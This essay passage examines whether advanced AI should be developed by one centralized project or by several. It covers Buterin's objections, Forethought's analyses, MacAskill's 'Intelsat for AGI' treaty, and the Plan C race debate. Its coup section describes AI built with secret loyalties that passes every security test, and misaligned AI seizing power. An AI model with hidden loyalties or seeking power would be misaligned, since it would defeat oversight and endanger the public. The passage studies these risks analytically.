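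- **Airborne spread:** He blames "centralized epistemology," meaning reliance on one body to decide what is true, for the World Health Organization's failure for years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. This example is firmer. The organization told the public in March 2020 that Covid was not airborne and revised its position in stages, so people can disagree about the length of the delay but hardly about whether there was one.
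- **Compulsion:** He says that forced social distancing and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash that may last for decades. Whether governments were wrong to impose them is a separate and contested question. Wiblin told him that the response may have gone too far, but that it might have been right for a disease twice as bad.

Buterin sees centralized control as a spectrum, with Bostrom's world of compulsory surveillance tags at the far end. He also counts milder cases, such as food and vaccine developers who resist public scrutiny and keep their methods secret.

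Few supporters of centralization would deny that central bodies make mistakes, so to show that decentralization is safer, Buterin would have to compare these failures with what goes wrong when nobody is in charge. He acknowledges some of those problems. He wrote in 2023 that local strongmen in old empires were sometimes free to steal and oppress because the emperor was far away. The Covid cases support a narrower point about correcting mistakes. Outside scientists could study airborne spread and publish their findings, and the World Health Organization eventually changed its advice. Outsiders would find it much harder to correct a laboratory that held the only superintelligence and controlled what everyone else could build.

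### Why such a government might never end

Bad governments usually end eventually, when their rulers die, their soldiers mutiny, or a foreign power defeats them. A world government would have no foreign rivals, and one with the robot armies Buterin fears would have little reason to worry about mutiny. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that a single all-powerful organization would control even "the expanding light cone," roughly everything anyone setting out from Earth could ever reach, so opponents could not escape by leaving the planet.

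AI could also free rulers from having to justify themselves. In 2023 Buterin quoted a post by a writer called 0xAlpha, who observed that even Hitler had to spend years persuading Germans to fight for more territory. The Crusaders, too, claimed to act in God's name when they wanted land and wealth. The need for an excuse imposed some limit on rulers, even though it did not prevent these wars. A commander of machines could ignore that limit and treat war as a game of chess.

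A monopoly would not necessarily become permanent, and its supporters propose ways to prevent that. Forethought wants member countries to adopt a temporary arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years, as the founders of the satellite organization Intelsat did. It argues that nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and that people would do better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce. Intelsat's members could rely on ordinary governments and courts to outlast the interim agreement. An AGI project might be stronger than any court by the time its agreement expired, so the members would have to build the expiry date into the AI's instructions or divide control so that no one could ignore the date.

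A different answer is the "pivotal act," which Buterin associates with the forum LessWrong. Developers would build a superintelligence to do one thing that made the world safer and then switch itself off. His example is an AI that completes the whole d/acc programme of defensive technology and destroys every large collection of AI chips, giving humanity a few more decades to prepare. The argument is that such an AI might be easier to build and agree on than one that governs indefinitely. If it worked as planned, it would avoid permanent rule, but a few people would still choose an act that changed the whole world, and everyone else would have to trust them to choose well and to let the machine stop.

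### Comparing the two disasters

Even if all three premises are true, a monopoly could still be the better choice. Wiblin told 80,000 Hours listeners that he worries most about rogue AI and almost as much about AI-enabled totalitarianism. He said people who share this ranking find central control worrying but perhaps "the lesser of two evils." According to him, most of them never wanted centralization and accept it because they think the alternative will end in disaster.

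If permanent tyranny would be as bad as human extinction, a monopoly is worth having only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. In 2024 both men put the risk of a terrible outcome from AI at around 10%. Even a monopoly that removed that risk completely would do more harm than good if it raised the risk of permanent tyranny by more than about ten percentage points. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% could accept a much larger increase in the risk of tyranny.

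People can reject the assumption that extinction and permanent rule by one government are equally bad. Extinction leaves no one to recover, whereas life under a permanent government could range from miserable to quite good. Supporters of centralization can also point out that competition carries its own risk of tyranny, since one competitor might win outright. Only the additional risk counts against a monopoly, and nobody can reliably measure it. Wiblin, discussing how fast to develop AI, called a 10% risk of disaster almost "maximally inconvenient." The problem is similar here, because the risk is too large to ignore but not large enough to justify every possible remedy.

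### One country racing to dominate

Buterin objects specifically to Aschenbrenner's plan for an American-led project. As Buterin describes it, the United States would race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to sign a protocol limiting how many machines it could run. He thinks this "could combine the flaws of multipolar races and centralization."

Buterin says little more about Aschenbrenner's plan, but his reasoning is easy to reconstruct. Supporters of open competition accept a race to avoid a monopoly, and MAGIC's founders make the opposite trade. Aschenbrenner's plan would bring both, first a race and then a monopoly. During the race, the United States and China would both have reason to hurry their testing. If the United States won, it would hold the kind of power that Buterin does not want anyone to have.

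The fear of losing could also make the race more dangerous. Forethought warns that if a project might become a world government, countries outside it are more likely to take shortcuts on safety or launch military strikes to stop it. A government may take much bigger risks to avoid permanent subordination than to avoid coming second in an ordinary market, where it can try again later.

Buterin's summary makes Aschenbrenner's plan sound harsher than it is, because it leaves out the safety work and the offer to other countries. The offer is weak because the winner would be free to break its promise not to attack. Forethought says outsiders need credible reassurances, but it does not explain what would make those reassurances credible once one side had overwhelming power.

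Buterin would prefer to limit everyone "on an equal footing" and do the hard work of organizing cooperation. He similarly objects that export controls on AI hardware embody the attitude that "we trust our side, but not the other side." Equal limits would give China less reason to fear that an agreement was a trap, but they would be difficult to negotiate. Buterin observes in the same essay that powerful actors are becoming less cooperative, and Forethought doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy to govern AGI. Supporters of the American plan can fairly say that an unequal agreement may be the only one available.

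They can also say that the two sides are not morally equivalent, and that a democracy's victory would be much better than a dictatorship's. Buterin can accept this and still object. His November 2026 essay appeals to the principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If believing you are on the right side is enough to justify racing for control, then leaders in Beijing who sincerely believe it are as justified as leaders in Washington.

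## Would one AGI project be safer than several?

Someone could share all of Buterin's worries about power and still think that a single project would lower the total risk. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tried to weigh the risks together in Forethought's December 2024 analysis of whether there should be just one Western AGI project. They use "centralizing" to mean leaving the West with one developer, by merging the existing ones or closing all but the leader. They asked how centralizing would affect racing among Western companies, racing with China, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

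### Racing among Western developers

A single developer could pause to test its systems without a Western competitor overtaking it. Hadshar and Davidson accept this but expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, partly because teams inside one project can race each other. The realistic alternative to a monopoly may also be several companies under rules that slow them all at the same time, rather than unregulated competition.

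Competition can even make companies more careful. They have reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can often tell when a model invents facts or deletes their files, but not whether a model that behaves well in daily use would pursue other goals once it had more power. Pressure from customers is therefore weakest against the failures that most worry supporters of centralization. Scrutiny by rivals is more promising, because other labs have staff who can run difficult tests.

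Hadshar and Davidson think the US government could feasibly regulate the harmful kinds of racing, but they list bad regulation among the main ways their conclusion could be wrong. Their argument depends on the government supervising several companies well, yet they do not trust the same government with a monopoly. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, noting that both arrangements need competent government to go well, so a government that handled one badly would probably have handled the other badly too. OpenAI and Anthropic's pledge in September 2026 suggests that rivals can at least promise to slow down without merging.

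### Racing with China

A longer American lead could make racing with China less urgent, but a merger would lengthen the lead only if it sped up the United States more than it sped up China. If the merger brought American AGI forward by six months and China's response brought Chinese AGI forward by eight, the American lead would shrink by two months.

A merger might not speed up the United States much, because one large project would probably be more bureaucratic than several companies, and fewer projects could mean fewer new ideas. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure of the overall effect, but their best guess is that China's response would make the race more intense. They could be wrong if China lacks the chips to compete or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly. Nobody has much evidence about how Chinese leaders would interpret an American decision to merge. They might respond differently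 to a merger that Washington presented as a safety measure, and backed with offers to China, than to one it presented as part of a race.

### Stealing the weights

A thief needs only one copy of a model. If several companies have equally capable models, the technology is only as secure as the least careful company, which is an advantage of having one project. But Hadshar and Davidson note that while the number of security systems to attack grows with the number of projects, the number of staff and buildings grows with the projects' total size. A single crash programme with far more employees than all the present companies combined could therefore give spies more people to bribe.

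Serious attacks on a single project might also begin before its defences were ready. Governments can protect several companies without merging them, either by supplying security or by setting high standards and making the companies pay to meet them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that stopping well-resourced states from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. That finding supports government involvement but doesn't show that a government can help only one developer.

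Hadshar and Davidson expect that a single project would be harder to steal from but that thieves would be more determined. They cannot say which effect would be larger, and they think the answer may depend on the thief. Better defences would stop many criminals and weaker states, so a merger would probably slow the spread of dangerous models. It might do less to stop China, which is among the most capable attackers.

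### Concentration of power and AI-enabled coups

Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that a merger would concentrate power, although they are unsure by how much. The single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. It also would not have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors. They consider this serious because future systems could let people shape their lives in ways nobody could before, and those without access would fall far behind.

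A single project would also be closer to the government. Several companies would have to share the president's attention, while a single project could expect much more of it. The project and the state would each become less independent of the other.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy:

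- **Openly loyal AI:** Heads of state or military commanders replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them alone, as in Buterin's fear of robot armies.
- **Secret loyalties:** Project leaders build AI that passes every security test but secretly serves them. Military robots with such a loyalty could carry out a coup after the army had deployed them.
- **Exclusive access:** A few senior people keep superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or hacking for themselves and use them to gain power until they can take over.

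Centralization would affect these routes differently. It would make exclusive access much easier, since no other Western developer would have similar systems and the project would face no competitive pressure to sell its own. Secret loyalties would be harder to detect, because most people able to detect them would work for the project. But competition can also help plotters, since a company racing its rivals has an excuse to skip inspections. Openly loyal AI depends more on how governments use the technology than on how many companies make it. A president could order obedient robots from five suppliers, though each additional supplier would add people who might refuse.

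Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose, among other remedies, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that a hidden flaw or loyalty in one provider's AI would not affect every system. A country with only one developer could not do this.

### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is "probably net bad", because they expect a large increase in concentrated power and only small gains in safety. They hold this view tentatively, but say more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralizing would be good. Much of their conclusion depends on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and say that a higher risk could outweigh the danger from concentrated power. They also admit that security might be good enough only at a single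 site, or that somebody might design a much safer single project than any they have seen.

Some supporters of centralization think this comparison doesn't matter because a monopoly is coming anyway. Training runs may become too expensive for more than one developer, or the leader may use AI to improve its AI until nobody can catch up. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs lead to few developers, but not necessarily one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Antitrust law also works against monopolies.

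To keep the leading AI developer from getting too far ahead, a government could require it to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the developer sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for its best model. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules could make total dominance very unlikely if governments carried them out well. But the second rule would spread power by giving more developers near-frontier weights, which would somewhat reduce security.

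### An example with invented numbers

The total risk from several projects depends heavily on whether they would fail for the same reasons, which the four headings leave out. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are five projects and that each has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that no other project could contain. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. If their failures are fully correlated, either all five fail or none does, and the total risk is 5%.

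Now suppose that a single project, with more time and fewer distractions, would have a 3% risk of catastrophe. It would also carry a risk, *c*, that somebody captured it and ruled permanently. If capture can happen only when there is no catastrophe, and would be just as bad, the single project's total risk is 0.03 + 0.97*c*. Setting this equal to the total for several projects gives the value of *c* at which the single project's advantage disappears.

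| Alternative to one project at 3% | Total catastrophe risk | Added capture risk that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Five projects, independent failures | 22.6% | about 20% |
| Five projects, half of each one's risk from a common flaw | 14.4% | about 12% |
| Two projects, independent failures | 9.8% | about 7% |
| Five projects, fully correlated failures | 5% | about 2% |

Every project in the right-hand comparison is equally dangerous, but the capture risk that a supporter of centralization could accept varies tenfold. The row for two projects also matters, because a country that wants fewer attempts does not have to cut them to one. Going from five independent projects to two achieves almost two-thirds of the reduction in catastrophe risk that going to one would, and it leaves a competitor in place.

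It is hard to know how correlated real failures would be. Carelessness, theft or a rushed release could happen at one company and not another, so these risks add up as the number of companies grows. But companies that train their systems in similar ways might all miss the same flaw. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence should expect a good deal of correlation, which weakens the argument that fewer attempts are safer. The monopoly's main advantage would then be its ability to stop, which would help only if it actually did so. If a 50% risk were common to all five projects, and a single project cut its own risk to 10% by waiting, the monopoly would be safer unless the added capture risk exceeded about 44%.

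The example treats each project's risk as fixed, although the number of projects would change it. Companies racing each other might each have a risk above 5%. A national project racing China might have a 5% risk too, and if failures were fully correlated, it would then have no safety advantage to offset the danger of capture. The example also assumes that one failure is fatal. If other developers' safe systems could contain a rogue one, having several projects would be safer than the table suggests. Several projects would also have more chances to find an alignment method that the rest could copy.

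Catastrophe and capture are also less separate than the formula makes them. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting a coup with AI would have to trust it with a great deal of power and could not easily keep it under human control at the same time. A misaligned system could use that opportunity to seize power. If so, a monopoly that is easier to capture is also more likely to end in the disaster it was meant to prevent, and the true break-even points are lower than those in the table.

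### Can good design limit the danger?

The best reply for centralization is that lawmakers could lower *c* by building the project well. Hadshar and Davidson themselves think that the difference between good and bad projects matters more than the number of them. The forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which compares a single dominant project to Tolkien's corrupting ring, suggests that designing its institutions could be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history". It adds that several projects could remove much of the worry.

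Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a project under direct US government control might be designed well, without saying whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems. Before each new stage, developers would have to make the case that going ahead was safe. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. The team estimating the risk of catastrophe would be separate from those working to reduce it, so that nobody assessed their own work.

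She also wants news of dangerous discoveries to reach top decision-makers quickly, and her model is CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. AI teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they scaled up computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones.

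These measures would help most against accidents, haste, and bad news failing to reach the leaders. They would help less if the leaders themselves were the danger. The reports would go to the board, named people in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams, so nobody outside the project and the executive branch would see them. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes stronger protection for whistleblowers and plans for responding to an internal power grab, but the division drawing up those plans would itself be part of the project.

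Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting what the project may do. It could carry out only the initial, most expensive stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Other rules could forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But they think no plan they have seen is nearly robust enough, and they ask what concretely would stop a project from ignoring its checks "once it has huge amounts of power". A company that shuts out its customers loses them to a competitor, but only the rules would deter a monopoly from doing so.

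### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a more ambitious design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). His "Intelsat for AGI" is meant to give one project a monopoly for at least a short time while ensuring that no single country controls superintelligence. To do this, it would leave day-to-day decisions to the United States and give partner countries a say in a few important ones.

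The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. He admits the arrangement is unfair to most of the world's population but thinks it may be the most the US government would accept.

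The main provisions are:

- **Votes:** Countries vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States holds 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that follow the rules 10%. Outside investors can buy the remaining 23%, but companies and individuals get no votes.
- **Major decisions:** Most questions need a simple majority, so the United States can settle them alone. Choosing the AI's basic goals, deploying a model, releasing its weights or amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
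- **Kill switches:** Half of the data centres are in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member have access to switches that shut them down.
- **Split weights:** The project encrypts its models and gives each founder a part. Decrypting them takes two-thirds of the founders.
- **Outside training:** Members may train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations only with the project's approval, and under oversight to check that it cannot do much to automate AI research.

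The limit on outside training is a thousand times higher than the one in the MAGIC proposal. Some recent models had probably passed 10^26 operations by September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) began collecting predictions of when anyone would reach 10^27. A researcher at Epoch AI estimates in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a training run of that size would take at least 200,000 AI chips. The limit would have affected only the largest companies at the time, but the project could change it as algorithms improved.

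The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. This would bring AGI sooner, a drawback MacAskill would gladly accept in return for a lead long enough to stop and start. He expects far more safety research to get done once AI systems can do it, so he would rather have extra months then than now. Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to its AI, some of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If a country refused, the project would cut it out of trade in AI.

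### Could the monopolist drop its own checks?

A weakness in the voting rules could give the United States a two-thirds majority on its own. If every share carried a vote, it would need almost 15 percentage points of support beyond its own 52. But companies don't vote, so its share of the votes would grow as they invested. If companies bought all of the 23% open to outsiders, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The same could be true at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

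In that case the United States could make every major decision alone if not for the requirement that two-thirds of the founders, six countries out of nine, agree. MacAskill's summary of the plan includes this requirement, but his draft treaty requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that wording the United States, the strongest member, might be able to amend the treaty by itself and legally remove the other limits. Better drafting could fix this, but it is still a telling mistake in one of the most careful plans available.

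The physical checks are meant for a government that breaks the rules. MacAskill's example is the United States taking full control of the data centres after the project has built AGI. To split the weights, he suggests a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, a computer would pick a random degree-five polynomial whose curve crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the secret key. Each founder would get one point on the curve. Any six points are enough to work out the curve and the key, but five reveal nothing about the key, because every possible key has a matching curve that passes through them.

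Splitting the weights, which MacAskill proposes only "if technically feasible", protects a model in storage. But the project has to decrypt the model to use it, on chips half of which are on American soil, where a determined government might copy it or prevent the founders from shutting it down. Kill switches would be a stronger deterrent, but in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept them. His milder alternative gives each founder a fraction of the chips, which it could destroy if it thought that others were cheating, though a cheating government would still have its own share.

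Insiders might be able to stage a coup without breaking into anything. The list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model, but unless deployment includes use within the project, a simple majority could decide who works with an unreleased system and for what. That would create the conditions for the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. A scaling policy approved by two-thirds of the votes would restrain such use only if it addressed internal use.

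A better safeguard is the leverage of the countries that supply chip-making equipment. MacAskill lists threatening to withhold that equipment among the ways to bring the US government into the project, and the same threat could later deter it from breaking its commitments. The threat would lose force once the project had stockpiled enough chips or its AI had worked out how to make them without foreign help. An intelligence explosion might make that happen within a few years.

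The original Intelsat gives some grounds for hope. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members, so some European countries had to agree. For some decisions, including budgets and launches, this requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. When they replaced the interim 1964 agreement in 1973, the United States accepted a cap of 40% on its votes, and the American company that had run the system lost the right to manage it.

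With Intelsat, a dominant country did give up formal control on schedule. But the United States had expected to do so, and keeping control would not have let it rule anyone. Other countries also had to build ground stations, or let Americans build them, before they could use the satellites. Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have higher stakes and greater military uses, and adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AGI than it did for satellites. Intelsat eventually lost much of its market to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, which is the kind of outside competition an AGI monopoly would be meant to prevent.

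MacAskill tentatively considers his plan the best feasible one, while Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralizing, but they are partly comparing different things. MacAskill argues mainly that an international project would be safer than a purely American one, since every partner would have reason to insist on checks. He is less sure it would be safer than well-regulated private companies, and his reservations include concentrated power and bad decision-making. He has become "more hesitant" since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that the gains from AI improving its own software will be fairly modest, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. If progress is slower, several developers have a better chance of keeping up with one another, and if customer demand leads companies to make AI safe, there is less need to gain time by creating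 a monopoly.

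## Should a safety-minded company race ahead to gain control?

A company could become the only builder of superintelligence by getting far enough ahead of everyone else, without any treaty or law. Around the start of November 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this idea in *Against SURA*, arguing that people who fear AI should not push the most careful companies to drop out of the race. Buterin published a rebuttal on November 28, and the debate continued into December. The obvious test case is Anthropic, which warns of AI's dangers while building some of the most capable models.

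### Stopping alone or keeping the lead

Scott Alexander coined the name SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", for a view he rejects. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a safety-minded company must stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on. Its employees must quit even if they work on alignment and think their employer is better than the competition. A safety-minded country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if, say, China keeps going. Alexander complains that supporters of SURA have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

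His own fallback is Plan C, which Buterin summarizes in four steps:

1. Companies that take misalignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies (there may be only one) agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into aligning one AI with human values.
4. They release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

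Alexander ranks racing ahead below two other options. His first choice, which he calls Plan A, is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a pause. Failing that, he wants the most safety-minded companies to negotiate a pause among themselves. If bargaining fails, he would rather the careful companies keep going than give up.

According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks a global pause probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures in which humanity survives depends on Plan C. A pause requires public awareness, informed politicians and technology to check that everyone has stopped, while Plan C requires people inside the leading companies who worry about alignment. Alexander fears that SURA would empty the companies of these people for the sake of a pause that may never happen, and he thinks it would even make a pause less likely.

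The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) makes a commercial version of the argument in *Three Points About AI Safety*. He argues that a company can add monitoring or accept a delay only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. That makes an immediate pause less urgent, but it also gives governments three years to negotiate one. In that time, a lead of a few months could disappear long before anyone needed it.

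Mowshowitz reads Plan C more broadly than Buterin does, to include everything people might do other than work for a global pause. The choice of reading affects how strong Alexander's argument looks, because everyone has reason to prepare for a world without a pause, but they can do so without helping a favoured company win.

### How Plan C resembles a nationalist race

Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in his argument, compares Plan C to a post by the American technology entrepreneur Suhail, whose tone he calls "openly domineering and jingoistic". He grants that Alexander is trying hard to do right under bad incentives. But he thinks the two plans are basically the same in practice: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, so we should build it before the bad people do.

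A nationalist who wins the race would want to keep the upper hand, whereas a company following Plan C is supposed to use its lead to work on alignment. That difference matters a great deal if the company keeps its word. But rivals can't check its intentions during the race, so they have much the same reason to speed up in either case.

Buterin then cites Alexander's older writing against him. In *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons*, an essay from the 2010s, Alexander praised "asymmetric weapons", methods that work better for people who are right. Logical debate is one, because true claims are easier to support with evidence. Violence is symmetric, since a punch hurts just as much when a bad person throws it. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this ideal. More chips and a longer head start would indeed help a reckless company as much as a careful one.

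Buterin also doubts that conflicts usually set right against wrong. He quotes a Chinese podcast about the Bitcoin block size war, a bitter dispute over how many transactions the network should handle at once. The podcast presents it as a tragedy in which both sides were right and one had to lose. If most conflicts are like this, people who fight without mercy because they are sure they are right will often destroy something as good as what they are defending. But some sides are worse than others, so Buterin would need to show that AI companies are more alike than Alexander thinks.

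Buterin attributes the change to a shift in the AI scene around San Francisco from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Roughly, people who used to look for rules everyone could live with now choose a group they trust and help it win. EconoTimes reports that he contrasts today's arguments over which companies, countries or elites should control AI with an earlier enthusiasm for open-source software and for internet protocols that anyone could use without permission. This fits Alexander's fallback better than his ranking as a whole, because Alexander's first choice, a pause agreed by every government, would need the largest coalition possible.

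### When every company thinks it is the safe one

Plan C is easiest to defend when there is one careful company and everyone knows which it is. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin warned that several laboratories might adopt the plan at once. Each could then see faster progress or weaker safeguards at the others as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. Trying to stay ahead would push the laboratories toward secrecy, and each would trust fewer people.

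An example with invented numbers shows how distrust could prevent a pause that both sides want. Suppose a company puts the chance of a good outcome at 90% if it and its rival both pause, 80% if only the rival pauses, 60% if neither does, and 50% if it pauses alone. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pause, the company does better by pausing when

90*p* + 50(1 − *p*) > 80*p* + 60(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above one half. Now suppose the company decides that its rival is more reckless than it had thought. The chance of a good outcome falls to 50% if neither pauses and to 30% if the company pauses alone. It should then pause only if *p* is above two-thirds. Both companies may still prefer a joint pause to anything else, but each needs more assurance before risking one, and each has more reason to doubt that the other will take the risk.

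The companies would also have to estimate *p* from what they could learn about each other. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that a conditional agreement requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and that companies tend not to act on such evidence. Alexander accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree. Without an agreement, Plan C would lose its second step and would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary race.

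Even if a company succeeded, most of the world would have little say. EconoTimes reports Buterin's complaint that the big laboratories' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries' populations and offer nothing enforceable to anyone else. A person in Nigeria or Indonesia would bear the risk of superintelligence going wrong without any legal claim on its profits. MacAskill's proposed treaty would at least promise cooperating countries cheap access to AI and a share of its profits. A company that won the race under Plan C would have made no such promise, and foreign governments might be unable to force it to make one afterwards.

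### What Buterin would do instead

Buterin treats SURA as one of several choices for people who work at frontier companies and think the work is too dangerous. According to EconoTimes, he also suggests two less confrontational choices, which are working only on things that benefit society and leaving the field with dignity. His definition of SURA is narrower than the view Alexander attacks. It is advice to someone who already believes their employer is being reckless, and it contains no rule about what whole countries must do.

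His advice for everyone else is mostly d/acc, and he has some sympathy for companies that publish their models' weights. But he also asks how he would pursue safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence was coming and more opposed to open weights. One of his proposals, a "transparent sandbox", might suit someone with those views. EconoTimes describes it as physically splitting a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organization controls all of them.

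MacAskill's international project would also split the weights, but it would have to recombine them to run the model. A sandbox could avoid recombining them if each country kept its own part, did its share of the computing, and passed intermediate results to the next. Any country could then stop the model by refusing to take part. Training and running the model this way would probably be slower, which is a serious disadvantage in a race, so the companies would need a reason to accept it. It also wouldn't answer Alexander's question, because a careful group that moved into a sandbox could still lose to a careless company outside it.

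### Lesser evils and doomsday devices

Alexander replied that he favours symmetric restraint and bargains that benefit everyone, but opposes pressing the better side to surrender once bargaining has failed. He offered four comparisons, which Ben Pace quotes in full in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026). Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He hates war but would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons but would not ask one country to give them up while its enemies kept theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he thinks is terrible, because bad people would dominate it if the good ones left.

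Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what makes the AI race so objectionable. In one of his own, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, should it reward the militia or arrest its members too? In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, and one country is building an arsenal so that it can threaten everyone before another country does. His last example is a company that worked on AI safety and now builds a doomsday device, because its people are more upstanding than a competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

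Pace is right that the world can survive a Democratic victory or a Ukrainian one, whereas a careful company in the AI race is building something that could itself kill everyone. But his Mexican example doesn't address Alexander's question of what to do when nobody has stopped the worse side, because the government has already stopped the cartels by the time it decides what to do about the militia. The doomsday company example doesn't have this problem, but it leaves open whether the company's competitor would finish the device anyway.

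Which set of comparisons fits better depends largely on how much safer the careful company would be. If its superintelligence had a 10% chance of killing everyone and its rival's had a 50% chance, the company would look like Alexander's lesser evil. At 45% and 50%, it would look much more like Pace's doomsday company.

### Which disagreements are about facts, and which about ethics?

Mowshowitz, who wrote before Buterin did, agrees with more of Alexander's case than his title suggests. He accepts that a global pause is the best option but may not happen, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He mainly disputes Alexander's claims about consequences. If every worried employee quit, Plan C would suffer, but he expects reasonable amounts of SURA to help even Plan C, and he thinks people who leave major laboratories while raising the alarm obviously get results. Studying what happened after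 past resignations could help resolve this factual disagreement.

Irving also disputes the consequences, by defending a kind of pause that Alexander's definition of SURA excludes. A company would stop its capabilities research and invite others to do the same. It would keep its staff by moving them to alignment and product work, and would resume training if no one else joined the pause. The company would still lose part of its lead, but it would have a plan in case the race continued. It is uncertain whether rivals would follow, but a company could find out by trying.

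Another factual question is whether alignment can be solved in the time a lead would provide. Some of Alexander's critics think this is nearly hopeless under Plan C, while Mowshowitz, also a critic, respects their arguments but isn't fully convinced.

People would still disagree about the ethics even if they all accepted the same forecasts. Suppose an engineer would lower the chance of human extinction from 20% to 18% by staying at a careful company. Someone who judges acts only by their results should tell the engineer to stay. A deontologist, who thinks some acts are wrong whatever they lead to, might say that nobody may help build a machine with a substantial chance of killing everyone. Mowshowitz also finds something evil in building such a machine, though he does not call himself a deontologist.

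Buterin's objection, that people should race only if they would accept everyone else racing too, is partly ethical. Alexander can answer that he wants a rule that binds everyone, and that following a rule others break may only help those who break it win. Buterin and Alexander also seem to disagree about how much say people outside the leading countries should have in the decision, which no forecast about AI could settle.

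### Anthropic's strategy

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's actions already amount to something like Plan C. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. It will then pause to use its lead for alignment research, before finishing the intelligence explosion and gambling on a pivotal act, one decisive use of AI to make the world safe. CA23 grants that this might be the best strategy if the risk of misalignment were negligible. It is also one of the few complete plans offered, and Anthropic's commercial success gives the company influence over policy.

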